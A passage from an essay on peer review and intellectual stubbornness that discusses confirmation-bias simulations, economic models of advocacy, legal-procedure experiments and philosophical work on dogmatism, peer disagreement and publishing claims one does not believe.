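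This may be right about effort, but a person can work hard on a theory without overrating the evidence for it. Peters also limits his claim to groups whose members hold varied opinions, often criticize one another, and share power and resources equally.

### A simulation of biased researchers

Stories like these can't show how often stubbornness helps, since we remember the stubborn people who turned out to be right. Computer simulations let researchers vary stubbornness and measure its effect. In 2010 Zollman simulated communities of researchers and found that they settled on the truth more often when members started with extreme opinions and so learned slowly. Sparse communication between members had the same effect.

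Gabriel and O'Connor (2024), in *Can confirmation bias improve group learning*, adapted his model to study confirmation bias. The simulated researchers, called agents, have two options, such as two treatments for the same disease. Option B succeeds 50% of the time and option A 49.9% of the time, but the agents don't know this.

Each agent's belief about each option is a beta distribution, which spreads the agent's confidence over all the possible success rates between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, which roughly count the successes and failures the agent has seen. The agent expects a success rate of α/(α + β). After seeing *s* successes in *n* trials, the agent updates by Bayes' rule, adding *s* to α and *n* − *s* to β. If α and β are both 2, the agent expects a rate of 0.5, and three failures lower this to 2/7, or about 0.29. If they are both 500, the same three failures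 lower it only to about 0.499. The program gives each agent random starting values of α and β between 0 and 4, so opinions differ at first and are easy to change.

In each round, every agent picks the option it expects to do better, tries it 1,000 times, and reports the result to the agents it is connected to. Without confirmation bias, agents update on every result they hear.

These groups usually find the better option, B, but they can settle on A by mistake. In a thousand trials B produces on average just one more success than A, while luck typically shifts the count by about 16 either way. A bad run for B can therefore persuade the whole group that A is better. Nobody then tries B again, so no new evidence corrects the mistake. A bad run for A does no lasting harm, because the group moves to B, which is better.

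Gabriel and O'Connor then add the bias. When an agent hears a result from somebody else, it works out λ, the probability it would have given to exactly that result. It accepts the result with probability

$$p_{\text{accept}} = \lambda^{t}$$

and otherwise ignores it. The number *t* measures how intolerant the agent is. At *t* = 0 it accepts everything, and we are back to the unbiased group. A result with λ = 0.05 has a 22% chance of acceptance at *t* = 0.5 and a 5% chance at *t* = 1. Agents always accept their own results.

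Agents with more settled opinions are harder to persuade, as seems to be true of people. Suppose somebody reports 650 successes in 1,000 trials. An agent whose α and β are both 2 expects a success rate of 0.5. Its λ is about 0.0014, and at *t* = 0.25 it accepts the report with probability 0.19. An agent whose α and β are both 50 expects the same rate but is surer of it. Its λ is about 0.0001, and it accepts the report with probability 0.10.

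With 1,001 possible results, though, even an expected result is improbable. The second agent accepts a report of exactly 500 successes, the result it thinks most likely, only about 30% of the time. So at this setting agents ignore most of the evidence they hear, including evidence that supports their own view, and the rule partly acts to reduce communication among all agents. Zollman had already found that less communication can help.

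Gabriel and O'Connor's second version of the rule addresses much of this worry. The agent considers only which option a result favours, and accepts the result with a probability equal to its confidence in that option raised to the power *t*. If an agent is 90% confident in A and *t* is 0.5, it accepts 95% of the results that favour A and 32% of those that favour B. This version is much closer to what psychologists mean by confirmation bias.

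In both versions, the more biased the agents were, the more often the group agreed on the better option. This held across group sizes and patterns of connection, with 1,000 runs for each setting. With the first rule at *t* = 0.25 and random connections, groups of four reached the right consensus in 75.7% of runs, groups of six in 87.5%, and groups of 25 in 99.7%. When Gabriel and O'Connor made the agents more resistant to evidence by letting them reject their own results as well, the rate rose to 81.9% for groups of four and 90.8% for groups of six, while groups of 25 had almost no room to improve.

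The explanation, as Popper and Solomon would expect, is that agents who favour B need more unfavourable results before they abandon it. The group therefore tests both options for longer, and a lucky run for A is less likely to end the inquiry.

Biased groups can take longer to reach a consensus. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, a student chapter on the same model, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) report that every unbiased group reached a consensus within 10,000 rounds, while a few biased groups at *t* = 0.75 still had not after 30,000. A group that needs a decent answer soon may do better without the bias. The benefit also depends on the problem being hard. If A succeeds 47.5% of the time instead of 49.9%, nearly every group gets the right answer without any bias.

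Stronger bias can instead split a group permanently. In another version of the model, agents discard any result they consider too improbable, where before they always had some chance of accepting it. Agents who favour A then find the evidence for B too improbable to count, so they never learn from it. As the cutoff gets stricter, the group splits more often and agrees on the better option less often, and with a very strict cutoff it almost always splits. Fewer agents end up with true beliefs under a strict cutoff than under a mild one, although a mild cutoff can do slightly better than none. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, also found that moderate bias helps, using a different model in which agents learn from rewards.

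These results seem to conflict with I. J. Good's theorem about free evidence. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that their biased agents make worse choices in the meantime because they ignore evidence, and gain only a better chance of settling on the truth in the end. Good's theorem is also about one person's decisions, whereas in the simulation one agent's choice affects what evidence the others will get.

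The model also assumes that agents test only the option they think is better, so someone must keep believing in B for anyone to keep testing it. Real scientists can test a theory they think is probably false, and a funding body can pay them to do it. Jingyi Wu and O'Connor argued in 2023 that science should get its variety this way and let scientists update properly on all the data. They think bias may still be useful where nobody can coordinate the search.

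A reviewer differs from these biased agents in a more basic way, because a reviewer can keep results from other people. When a biased agent ignores a result, everybody connected to the agent who produced it still sees it, but a referee who gets a paper rejected may delay or prevent others from seeing it. The simulations support stubborn researchers who go on sharing everything, but they don't support stubborn referees who block papers.

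### Paying two people to look

Economists have a separate argument for advocates that does not depend on bias. It is about how to get people to look for evidence when nobody can see how hard they are looking. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gave the argument its standard form, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates it in a simple model.

Suppose an education ministry must decide whether to extend the reading programme to every school, scrap it, or leave it as it is. There may be good evidence for extending it and, independently, good evidence for scrapping it. If only one kind turns up, the ministry should act on it. If both or neither turn up, it should leave the programme as it is. Each kind of evidence requires a separate search, which takes the investigator one unit of effort and succeeds with probability 0.3.

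The ministry can't write a contract that pays for effort, because it can't observe effort. It also can't pay for good evidence, because no court could settle whether the evidence was good enough. But everyone can see the ministry's final decision, so it can make pay depend on that.

The ministry could hire two advocates, one paid if it extends the programme and the other paid if it scraps it. If both search, each wins when she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An advocate who doesn't search can't win. A prize of 1/0.21, or about 4.76, is just enough to make searching worthwhile, and the ministry expects to pay each advocate 1, for a total of 2.

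Suppose one neutral investigator does both searches. If the ministry paid him when it left things alone, he could earn the money by doing nothing, so it pays him only when it changes something, in either direction. One search gives him a 0.30 chance of being paid, and two give him 0.42. The second adds only 0.12 because it sometimes turns up evidence that cancels the first. He therefore needs a prize of 1/0.12, or 8.33, to do both, and the ministry expects to pay him 3.5 for work that two advocates would do for 2. If each search succeeded half the time or more, the second would not raise his chances of being paid, and no prize would be large enough.

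The problem is worse if he can see the result of the first search before starting the second. Once he has found a good argument for extending the programme, he can only lose by looking for arguments against it. To keep him looking, the ministry would have to pay him more for leaving the programme as it is than for a change. But if his first search finds nothing, it would have to pay him more for a change. It can't do both, so if he gets the same prize for a change in either direction, he will sometimes stop early. An advocate doesn't have this problem, because nobody asks her to look for evidence for the other side and she never gains by finding it.

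*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, extends the argument to contracts that also reward the information itself, and finds that partisan investigators still cost less than impartial ones.

Beniers and colleagues add that real advocates often work in turn. Spending ministries make the case for their budgets before the finance ministry looks for cuts. This order makes it cheaper to motivate the second investigator. If the first investigator has found something, the second can no longer win outright, but the paymaster knows this and can reward her for cancelling the first one's case. Journals use the same order, with the author searching first and submitting what he has found, and the referee then looking for whatever might cancel it.

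This model assumes that nobody can forge or hide evidence, an important assumption because real advocates do hide it. Beniers and colleagues cite earlier work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts on advocates who can conceal evidence but not alter it. A decision maker who doesn't allow for the advocates' motives is more likely to hear the relevant facts if several advocates want different outcomes, because one may reveal what another conceals.

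Theorists disagree about whether a judge should listen to two advocates or investigate for herself. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the side that probably knows more and rule against it if it produces nothing. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither procedure is better in general. In their model, the adversarial judge compares the best piece of evidence on each side, while the inquisitor averages all of it. Suppose five studies of the programme give effects of +9, 0, −1, −2 and −3. The average is +0.6, but the midpoint of the two extremes is +3 because of one unusual study.

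### Courts in the laboratory

In 1972 the psychologists John Thibaut and Allan Lind and the lawyer Laurens Walker tested an old claim that the adversarial system keeps judges from making up their minds too soon. They led some participants to expect that the accused in an assault case had acted unlawfully. All the participants then heard the same facts, either from one presenter or from two opposing presenters, and judged the case. The expectation influenced verdicts less when two opponents presented the facts.

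This supports the use of advocates, but the support rests on their effect on a biased judge. The experimenters supplied the facts, so nobody could gain by searching harder or hiding something. The judges also did not argue for either side, whereas a referee who has already filed objections is like a judge who has also spoken for the prosecution.

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues (2000) compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures bring out hidden facts. Participants played the parties and the judge in a dispute that depended on information the judge lacked. The parties asked the questions in the adversarial version, and the judge asked them in the inquisitorial version. The adversarial procedure did better when both parties knew something about the hidden facts, and the inquisitorial one did better when only one party did. An opponent needs some clue to know what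 to ask. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) then studied how the two procedures decide when the decisive facts stay hidden, a case for which Shin had predicted a systematic difference.

Peer review is usually more like the second situation. The reading study's author knows which comparison groups he tried and how the test changed in the second year. The referee knows about studies of this kind in general but has no private information about this one. If the laboratory results carry over, she will learn more by asking him direct questions, as an inquisitor would, than by arguing against the paper with the little she knows. But the experimenters studied students in a mock dispute, which is very different from refereeing for a journal.

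### When the partisan is the reviewer

*How should we lead our intellectual lives?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog essay on intellectual virtue, accepts most of the case for bias. When people disagree, those most sensitive to the evidence against a view criticise it and those most sensitive to the evidence for it defend it, so the group examines the view more thoroughly than one open-minded person usually could. But arguments between very biased people may persuade nobody, and discussion among people who already agree pushes them further in the same direction. The essay therefore proposes that debaters can be as closed-minded as they like, provided that the judges, jurors, moderators and editors are open-minded.

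Every argument in this section relies on some person or group that responds to reasons or evidence. Mercier and Sperber need listeners who give in to good reasons. Dewatripont and Tirole need a decision maker who acts on whatever the advocates find, and the simulated groups need agents who sometimes accept unwelcome results. Peters allows individual scientists to answer criticism even if they would never give up their view, but he says the group must stay willing to do so.

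A referee both raises objections and recommends a decision, so whether her partisanship helps depends largely on which of the two the editor relies on.

Consider the earlier 100 papers, 60 of them sound, with the same scoring. Suppose an impartial referee finds the fault in 60% of the unsound papers, and a partisan, who wants the paper to fail, looks harder and finds it in 90%. Assume first that the editor can tell a real fault from an invented one. With the impartial referee, he accepts the 60 sound papers and 16 unsound ones, for 44 points. With the partisan, he accepts the 60 sound papers and only 4 unsound ones, for 56. The partisan's reluctance to admit that a paper is good does no harm, because the editor ignores it.

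If the editor can't judge the objections himself, he learns no more from the partisan's reports than from those of the colleague who accepts everything, because the partisan can always find something to say and objects to all 100 papers. His best choice is then to accept every paper, which scores 20 points. He still scores 44 with the impartial referee, who objects only when she has found a real fault.

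The figures are invented, and a real editor can check some objections but not others. He can see that the schools volunteered, but he probably can't tell whether three years of earlier scores are enough, which is why he asked a specialist. He needs her to judge questions like that, and a second partisan wouldn't solve the problem unless he could tell which of the two had the better argument.

Whether partisanship helps also depends on who else is arguing. In court each side has an advocate, but in peer review the author argues for the paper and the referee may be the only person with a reason to look for faults. Some partisanship in her first report could therefore restore the balance. After the rebuttal, the editor has heard both sides and wants to know who was right. If the referee keeps arguing, the editor has two advocates and no specialist to judge between them. Peters's condition about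 power also fails at this point, because the referee's recommendation can get the paper rejected and the author has no such power over her.

An editor could have different people attack and judge a paper. One referee could argue against it, and another, who hadn't filed any objections, could read the exchange and recommend a decision. That takes more of the specialists' time, which journals are already short of. Having one referee do both takes less time, but it works only if she can stop arguing against the paper when she starts to judge it.

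## The case for holding firm

A partisan reviewer can help her field even when she is wrong about a paper. Some philosophers defend firmness on different grounds. They think someone who cares only about the truth may rightly keep a belief even when she can't answer an argument against it. If so, a referee who finds no fault in the author's reply and still recommends rejection may have done nothing wrong.

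### The answer that comes too late

The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer wrote a short treatise on how to win disputes, translated into English as *The Art of Being Right* and *The Art of Controversy*. He writes that if we were honourable, we wouldn't care whether the truth favoured us or our opponent. But he thinks we are vain about our intellects, and that most of us speak before we think and then want to have been right.

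He still partly defends this stubbornness. We often start from a firm belief, and an opponent seems to refute it. If we gave way at once, we might discover later that we had been right but had given a bad proof because a good one didn't occur to us in time. So we make it a rule to attack a counterargument even when it looks sound, hoping to find a flaw in it or a better proof of our own.

Schopenhauer relies on the difference between a claim and one argument for it. In the reading study, the author can use the records to answer the referee's argument that the volunteer schools were already improving, but the records don't prove the programme worked. The next morning the referee may remember that schools often hire an extra teacher in the year they join such a programme, which would explain the rise equally well.

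But the author may also think of something better on the way home, so the referee can't assume that a delay will favour her. She can conclude only that having no answer after ten seconds is weak evidence against her position, since she would often fail to find a good answer that quickly even if one existed.

### How much an unanswered argument should count

Suppose the referee gives the author's claim a probability of 20%, then meets him at a conference, where he argues for it in person. He is a superb debater, and she thinks he would leave her without an answer 95% of the time if he were right and 85% of the time if he were wrong. If he does, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and by Bayes' rule her probability rises from 20% to about 22%.

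She has lost the argument completely and has correctly made little change to her estimate that he is right, because she expected to lose whether or not he was. Finding an answer to his argument should have changed her estimate much more. She had a 5% chance of finding one if he is right and a 15% chance if he is wrong, a ratio of one third, so finding one would have lowered her estimate to about 8%. Raising it past 50% would take thirteen independent defeats like the first, and repeated conversations with the same man are not independent.

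Suppose she then spends a week with his argument and his data. If he is right, she would still have no answer 90% of the time. If he is wrong, she would have none only 30% of the time, because his skill as a speaker no longer helps him and she has time to look things up. If she still has no answer after the week, the ratio for the whole episode is 3, and she should be 43% confident that he is right. Most of the change in her confidence comes after the conversation. This seems to be the sound part of Schopenhauer's advice, provided that she does go back to the argument.

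The blogger Scott Alexander describes the extreme case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2019. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so convincing that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this continued for several more rounds.

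He got out by reading other cranks. Each had an overwhelming case, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since most of these arguments had to be wrong and all of them had convinced him, he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and refuses to let a clever argument move him. He points out that this is correct Bayesian behaviour, because if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.

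People rarely know even roughly how often a false argument leaves them without an answer, but he could estimate this from his reading. The referee's 85% was a guess, and a referee who wanted to keep her verdict could guess 94% instead.

Alexander limits his advice to fields where he knows little and deceptive arguments are common. He also admits that somebody has to take strange ideas seriously, because otherwise nobody would find out when a basic belief is wrong. This second point restricts how far a referee can follow him. A layman can ignore arguments about the Bronze Age because he can defer to professors. The referee is one of the people he defers to, and if she also says she can't judge, the editor gains nothing by asking her.

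### Knowing that the other side is wrong

Jeremy Fantl makes a bolder argument in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), he counts you as open-minded towards an argument when you are willing to lose some confidence in your own view if you spend time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. He thinks you sometimes shouldn't be open-minded in this sense. For example, if you know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone when he shot President Kennedy, you shouldn't be open-minded towards the argument that he was acting under orders.

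Fantl reaches this conclusion in three steps. First, you can know something even if you can't fault an argument against it. Zeno's arguments that nothing moves are hard to fault, but we still know that things move. Second, when you know a fact, you should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason to do. If you know a glass contains petrol, you don't drink it. Third, the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion. So if you know the conclusion is false, you know the argument is misleading, and you should disregard it.

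If I know that something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading, and I should disregard misleading evidence. So once I know anything, I can disregard all future evidence against it. Saul Kripke presented this argument in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman put it into print the following year. The conclusion is plainly dogmatic, and most philosophers have treated reasoning like this as a puzzle to solve.

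The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates the problem with a parked car. I know my car is in the car park. My reliable colleague Doug then tells me he saw a car just like mine towed away. Since I know where my car is, may I conclude that his report is misleading?

Harman's answer, which became the standard one, is that getting the evidence can destroy the knowledge. Say I was 99% sure of where my car was, and Doug is fifty times as likely to make his report if the car is gone as if it's still there. After he speaks, the odds that the car is still there drop from 99:1 to 99:50, or about 66%. I no longer know where my car is, so I no longer know that Doug is wrong. Beforehand I could have said, "If Doug ever reports that, he'll be mistaken", but I have to give this up once he does.

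Kripke noticed that a quick-thinking dogmatist could avoid Doug altogether. If she never hears the evidence, she never loses the knowledge that gave her reason to avoid it. The philosopher Bob Beddor uses I. J. Good's theorem to reply that it is irrational for her to plan now not to look at free evidence, since a rational person would always look at it when the time came.

If I know that a coin is fair, a short run of heads doesn't destroy that knowledge, but it would be dogmatic to ignore this weak evidence. Suppose one coin in a thousand has two heads. Five heads in a row raise the probability that I have such a coin from 0.1% to about 3%, so I still have good reason to think it's fair. But if I dismiss that result as misleading, and do the same with five more heads, I will miss that after ten heads in a row the coin is slightly more likely than not to have two heads.

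The philosopher Rachel Fraser adds that a dogmatist can even gain confidence by discarding evidence. When the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with charged droplets, he set aside some drops because their values fell too far from the plausible range. The remaining drops agreed better and gave him a more precise figure, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1923. Gerald Holton went through the notebooks in 1978 and was shocked by how much contrary data Millikan had left out. Fraser thinks it would be viciously circular to defend Millikan by saying that the good data had exposed the bad, as a finished jigsaw shows which pieces came from another box. A referee reasons similarly if she dismisses every study that contradicts her as flawed, and then counts the lack of sound studies against her as support.

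Sharon and Spectre object in *Dogmatism Repuzzled* that Harman's solution works only after the evidence arrives. On his account, merely knowing where I parked still lets me know beforehand that any evidence against my belief will be misleading. Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, denies that I can know this even beforehand. In his example, a student named Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also believes that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her the exam was off, it would be off. So she knows about the exam without knowing that all evidence against it would be misleading.

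If Simpson is right, we can agree with Fantl that we may disregard an argument we know to be misleading, but we will know this much less often than he thinks. This account seems to fit a competent referee better, since she can be sure that a paper is unsound and still name a result that would show she was mistaken.

Fantl says that his principle isn't complete advice, since people can wrongly think that they know. Similarly, it is safe to serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, but a cook who is mistaken about the ingredients could kill somebody by relying on that fact. The principle doesn't apply to the referee who gives the author's claim a 20% probability, because she doesn't know that it is false. For people who are nearly certain, to whom it does apply, Fantl's advice and Bayes' rule lead to almost the same result. Someone who gives the Oswald conspiracy a 1% probability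 and then loses to our skilled debater should raise it to about 1.1%.

Fantl also holds that an expert who can't find a flaw in an argument should lose more confidence than an amateur who can't. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, doubts that being an amateur protects knowledge in this way. By Fantl's account, Ballantyne worries that the amateur ought to do what an expert would do in her place. Fantl replies that the amateur may reasonably presume an expert would find the mistake.

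The likelihood ratio supports Fantl here, at least for an amateur who has only the argument to go on. Amateurs often can't answer bad arguments, so an amateur's failure to answer one is weak evidence that the arguer is right. But suppose an expert would fail to answer 95% of the time if the arguer were right and only 25% of the time if he were wrong. Her likelihood ratio is 3.8, so if she gave him a 20% chance of being right beforehand, she should now give him nearly 49%. Editors choose referees for their expertise, so a referee has less excuse than most people for dismissing an argument she can't fault.

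### When an equal disagrees

Sometimes the only evidence against a belief is that another competent person rejects it. Suppose two referees have read the same paper and data and have equally good records, which makes them what philosophers call epistemic peers. One gives the paper's claim a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. On conciliatory views, each should move substantially towards the other when they compare notes, while on steadfast views at least one of them may sometimes keep her original estimate.

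The best-known conciliatory position is the equal weight view, on which both referees should end up at 0.5. Kelly rejects this view, but *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* includes some of the simple cases in which it is very plausible. In one, two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race from the finishing line, and one sees Horse A win while the other sees Horse B win. In another, two people's thermometers have equally good records but read 68 and 72 degrees, and neither person should favour a reading because it came from her own thermometer.

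Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view by considering what would follow if you could favour your own judgement even slightly. Suppose that whenever you and an equally good friend disagree about who won a race, you may be 70% confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would be practically certain that you had been right more often than your friend, and you would conclude that you were the better judge. But you would have learned none of the results. You would only have compared your friend's answers with your own, which can't show who is better. Elga says this conclusion would be absurd even if you happened to be the better judge.

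David Christensen, another philosopher sympathetic to splitting the difference, gives a hard case for that view. You and a friend work out what you owe for a modest dinner. You get $28 and your friend gets $280. Surely you needn't move halfway to your friend's answer. Elga agrees, because before doing the sum you would already have expected that, if your friend's answer struck you as crazy, your friend had probably made the mistake. He holds that your confidence should match how likely you would have thought, before working through the question, that you would be right in this kind of disagreement. If your friend finds your answer equally crazy, and past disputes like this have gone each way half the time, you should be 50% confident that you are right.

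Kelly objects that the equal weight view gives the evidence itself no role. Two referees who start at 0.8 and 0.2 must both move to 0.5 whether the data strongly support the claim or strongly oppose it. He also imagines two people whose shared evidence supports a probability of only 0.3. One misjudges it as 0.7 and the other as 0.9, so they settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is the reasonable opinion, although neither person has corrected their mistake. Kelly argues that peers' opinions are evidence, just as litmus paper turning red is, but that there is no reason to let them override everything else.

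Kelly still thinks a peer's disagreement should count. He describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time. Each examines it independently and declares it unsound. She would still be unreasonable to stay practically certain, because she knows that people sometimes make mistakes they can't see. If the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should lower it a little. What she should believe depends on both the proof and the verdicts. Kelly calls this the total evidence view.

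Elga is right that disagreement alone gives neither referee a reason to prefer her own judgement, and Kelly is right that the paper itself still counts as evidence. But, as Kelly grants, a referee who has misread the data may feel just as sure as one who has read them well, so she can't tell at the outset which she is. Her best response is to reassess the paper, looking hardest at the point where the two reports diverge. Referees do often move towards one another's scores, but moving halfway without rereading would be as poor a response as not moving.

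The equal weight view is also less demanding in practice than it seems. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and nearly every related question. Ann thinks Beth is intelligent and honest, but less likely than she is to be right about abortion, so she needn't give Beth's view equal weight. Two referees from rival schools of method could say the same of each other. This is a convenient excuse for anyone who would rather not listen, but Elga insists that everyone should hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view still requires far more deference than most people show.

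Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out a further oddity of the equal weight view. Some of those who reject the view are peers of those who hold it, so anyone who accepts it must become less confident of it.

### What a referee can use

An author is not quite the referee's peer. He knows his data better than she does, and he would believe in his paper in almost any case, so his confidence is weak evidence, though his arguments can be stronger. She can reasonably refuse to change her verdict in the middle of a conversation, or on the day a forceful letter arrives. She can allow for his skill at arguing by asking how often he would have left her without an answer even if he were wrong, preferably with some past cases in mind. Then she has to reopen the question in private, where that skill counts for less, and accept a larger change if she still has no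 answer.

The referee must still read the letter. Fantl thinks that someone who knows an argument is misleading may sometimes decline to engage with it, but the editor has asked her to assess this paper and these arguments. If she is so sure of the answer that nothing in the letter could matter, she should tell the editor so before he waits for her report.

She also can't put the author's success down to skill in arguing when he points out a mistake that she can check. Suppose she had written that the rise in scores disappears once larger schools are given more weight, and he shows that she swapped the sizes of two schools. She checks, and he is right. Her figures would be wrong however well or badly he argued. If that objection was what took her from 0.5 to 0.2, she should go back to 0.5. She may still hope, as Schopenhauer would, to think of a better objection, but until she does she can't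 keep counting the one that failed.

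## Defending a claim without believing it

A referee who no longer counts a failed objection against a paper may still suspect that the objection has some merit and want to keep working on it. Several philosophers think she can do so honestly, because a person can defend a claim in public without believing it. She could then argue for the objection while updating her own beliefs impartially. These philosophers mostly have in mind people who write research rather than review it, and they assume that arguing for a claim needn't change how strongly you believe it. Psychologists and economists have tested that assumption.

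### Endorsing a theory

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth from Madagascar. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use the colours to signal to one another. Nobody has done the behavioural studies that would test it, and Ellie thinks the older explanation is more likely. But few people are working on the newer one, so she takes it up. She gathers evidence for it, answers objections in print, and sometimes states flatly that it is right. Away from work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

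Fleisher thinks Ellie is behaving as a good researcher should, and he calls her attitude endorsement. Somebody who endorses a claim in a field of research is ready to assert it there, feels obliged to defend it, uses it as a premise and plans her work around it. She sticks with it even when there is a good deal of evidence against it. She must not know that the claim is false, and must be aiming to help the field's inquiry go well.

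The rule for belief is stricter than the rule for endorsement. You shouldn't believe something you think is more likely false than true. Suppose Ellie gives the signalling hypothesis a probability of 0.3, and a new study's result is twice as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. Her odds fall from 3:7 to 3:14, which lowers her probability to about 0.18. She should accept the full drop, but she can still endorse the hypothesis. Her reasons for endorsing it include facts about the field that have no bearing on whether it is true, such as how few people are pursuing it.

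If people can defend a claim without believing it, there is much less need for biased researchers. Like the stubborn agents in Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations, Ellie keeps an unpopular option under consideration, but she does so without misjudging the evidence.

It may sound insincere of Ellie to assert a theory she doubts. Fleisher argues in *Endorsement and Assertion* that endorsement can justify such assertions in research, and in *A Defense of Endorsement* that they can be sincere because they don't deceive anyone. That seems fair when her readers are other entomologists who know how people in the field talk, but a journalist reading the same paper could easily conclude that she believes the theory.

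### Setting other people's opinions aside

Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* starts from the conciliatory view of disagreement. If that view is right, philosophers can't rationally believe most of their controversial positions, because equally able colleagues reject them. Barnett thinks many philosophers work best on views that seem right to them, so he doesn't want them to argue for whichever side they are assigned, as competitive debaters do. He suggests that a philosopher should hold whatever view seems best supported when she sets aside whether her peers agree. Her degree of belief in it, which takes everything into account, may be much lower.

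He illustrates this with a team of five solving a logic problem whose answer is either p or not-p. Each member works alone for a minute, then they vote one after another, and the team submits the majority's answer. Vi gets such problems right 90% of the time, and the others 75%. You are one of the others and arrive at p, but Vi votes first, for not-p. The odds that you are right are 0.75 × 0.1 to 0.25 × 0.9, or 1 to 3, so you should be only 25% confident in your own answer.

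Voting for the answer you worked out yourself still makes sense. The team is right 90% of the time if everybody copies Vi, but about 93% of the time if everybody votes for their own answer, because the others can outvote Vi when she is wrong.

An editor who consults three referees is better off if each one reports how the paper looks to her, even when she suspects that a more experienced colleague who disagrees is right. If the second referee reads the first one's report and adopts its verdict, the editor counts one reading of the paper twice.

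This gives a referee less freedom than it may seem to. Barnett's philosopher ignores the fact that other people disagree, but not their arguments. When the author of the reading study sends three years of earlier test scores, the referee has to count them, because they are evidence about the schools. Barnett also says that people shouldn't set aside evidence of their own biases. In his example, an admissions committee member who learns that she tends to favour male applicants should try to correct for it.

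He also explains when each attitude is appropriate. Suppose that 45 out of 50 doctors think drug X works better than drug Y, and that such majorities have been right nine times out of ten. Holly is one of the five who favour Y. She should prescribe X to her patients, but she can sensibly do her research on Y. In another example, Gavin is an expert who likes a policy that most other experts think harmful. If he is the governor and can veto it alone, he should. If he is one member of an advisory committee, he should argue for it, because the others can spot his mistakes and may learn something if he is right.

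### Publishing what you don't believe

Plakias (2019), in *Publishing without belief*, argued that there is nothing wrong with philosophers publishing conclusions they doubt. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, defend the same practice in science. They imagine a scientist, Zahra, who comes up with a new hypothesis after months of careful work. The existing research is on balance against it, and she doesn't fully believe it, but she submits a paper arguing for it. The referees are sceptical too, but they recommend the paper because she has followed the best practices of her field. Later research shows that the hypothesis was false. Dang and Bright think Zahra acted exactly as a scientist should.

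One of Dang and Bright's reasons is that a field needs to divide its work among rival hypotheses, at most one of which can be true. Another is the pessimistic induction, which says that since so many past theories turned out to be false, present ones probably will too. A scientist who took this seriously would publish very little if she had to believe all her conclusions. Dang and Bright apply a different standard to what scientists tell policy-makers and the public.

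From 1907 to 1912 the physicist William Henry Bragg argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays were made of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. In 1908 he wrote in *Nature* that the proof for gamma rays carried over "almost surely" to X-rays. But in 1910 he wrote in a private letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that his model was only the best anybody could devise at present, and that he had "no right to claim more". In 1912 an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which settled the matter against him.

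Buckwalter (2022), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same case. He thinks authors should believe the central claims they publish, and he takes Bragg's letter and the hedges in Bragg's papers as signs that Bragg accepted this rule. Buckwalter argues that we can't choose our beliefs but form them in response to evidence, so an author's belief in a claim is always at least slight evidence that it is true. Readers also have to trust authors about a great deal that never appears in print, and he thinks this trust would suffer if authors had no duty to be sincere. He calls this an empirical hypothesis but offers no data on it.

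Buckwalter's rule is milder than it appears. It doesn't cover every sentence, and authors can later change their minds without breaking it. An author who doubts her conclusion can still publish it with a qualification. If she isn't convinced that we live in a computer simulation, for example, she can write that the evidence strongly suggests we do. Bragg could have published the sentence he wrote to Sommerfeld and still made every argument for his particles.

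Plakias (2022) replies in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* that hedged papers attract less attention, and that hedging doesn't help people who distrust their own judgement. She imagines Rayna, a conscientious but insecure philosopher who publishes a chapter of her thesis because her adviser suggests it. Her argument is correct, but when critics attack it she loses what little confidence she had in it. She goes on defending it anyway. Stating her degree of belief more carefully wouldn't help her, because she doesn't trust herself to judge it. Plakias thinks that a belief rule would reward overconfident authors and discourage people like Rayna.

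Plakias is persuasive about Rayna, but not about every author with doubts. Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, asks whether a reader who learns that an author doesn't believe her own conclusion should find out why. It seems that he should. Suppose the reading study's author doubts his result because he tried four other comparison groups and the programme seemed to do nothing in any of them. His readers need to know that, whereas Rayna's lose nothing if she keeps her insecurity to herself. An author's main duty, then, is to disclose his reasons for doubt, and a rule that authors must believe their claims is an indirect way of getting him to do so.

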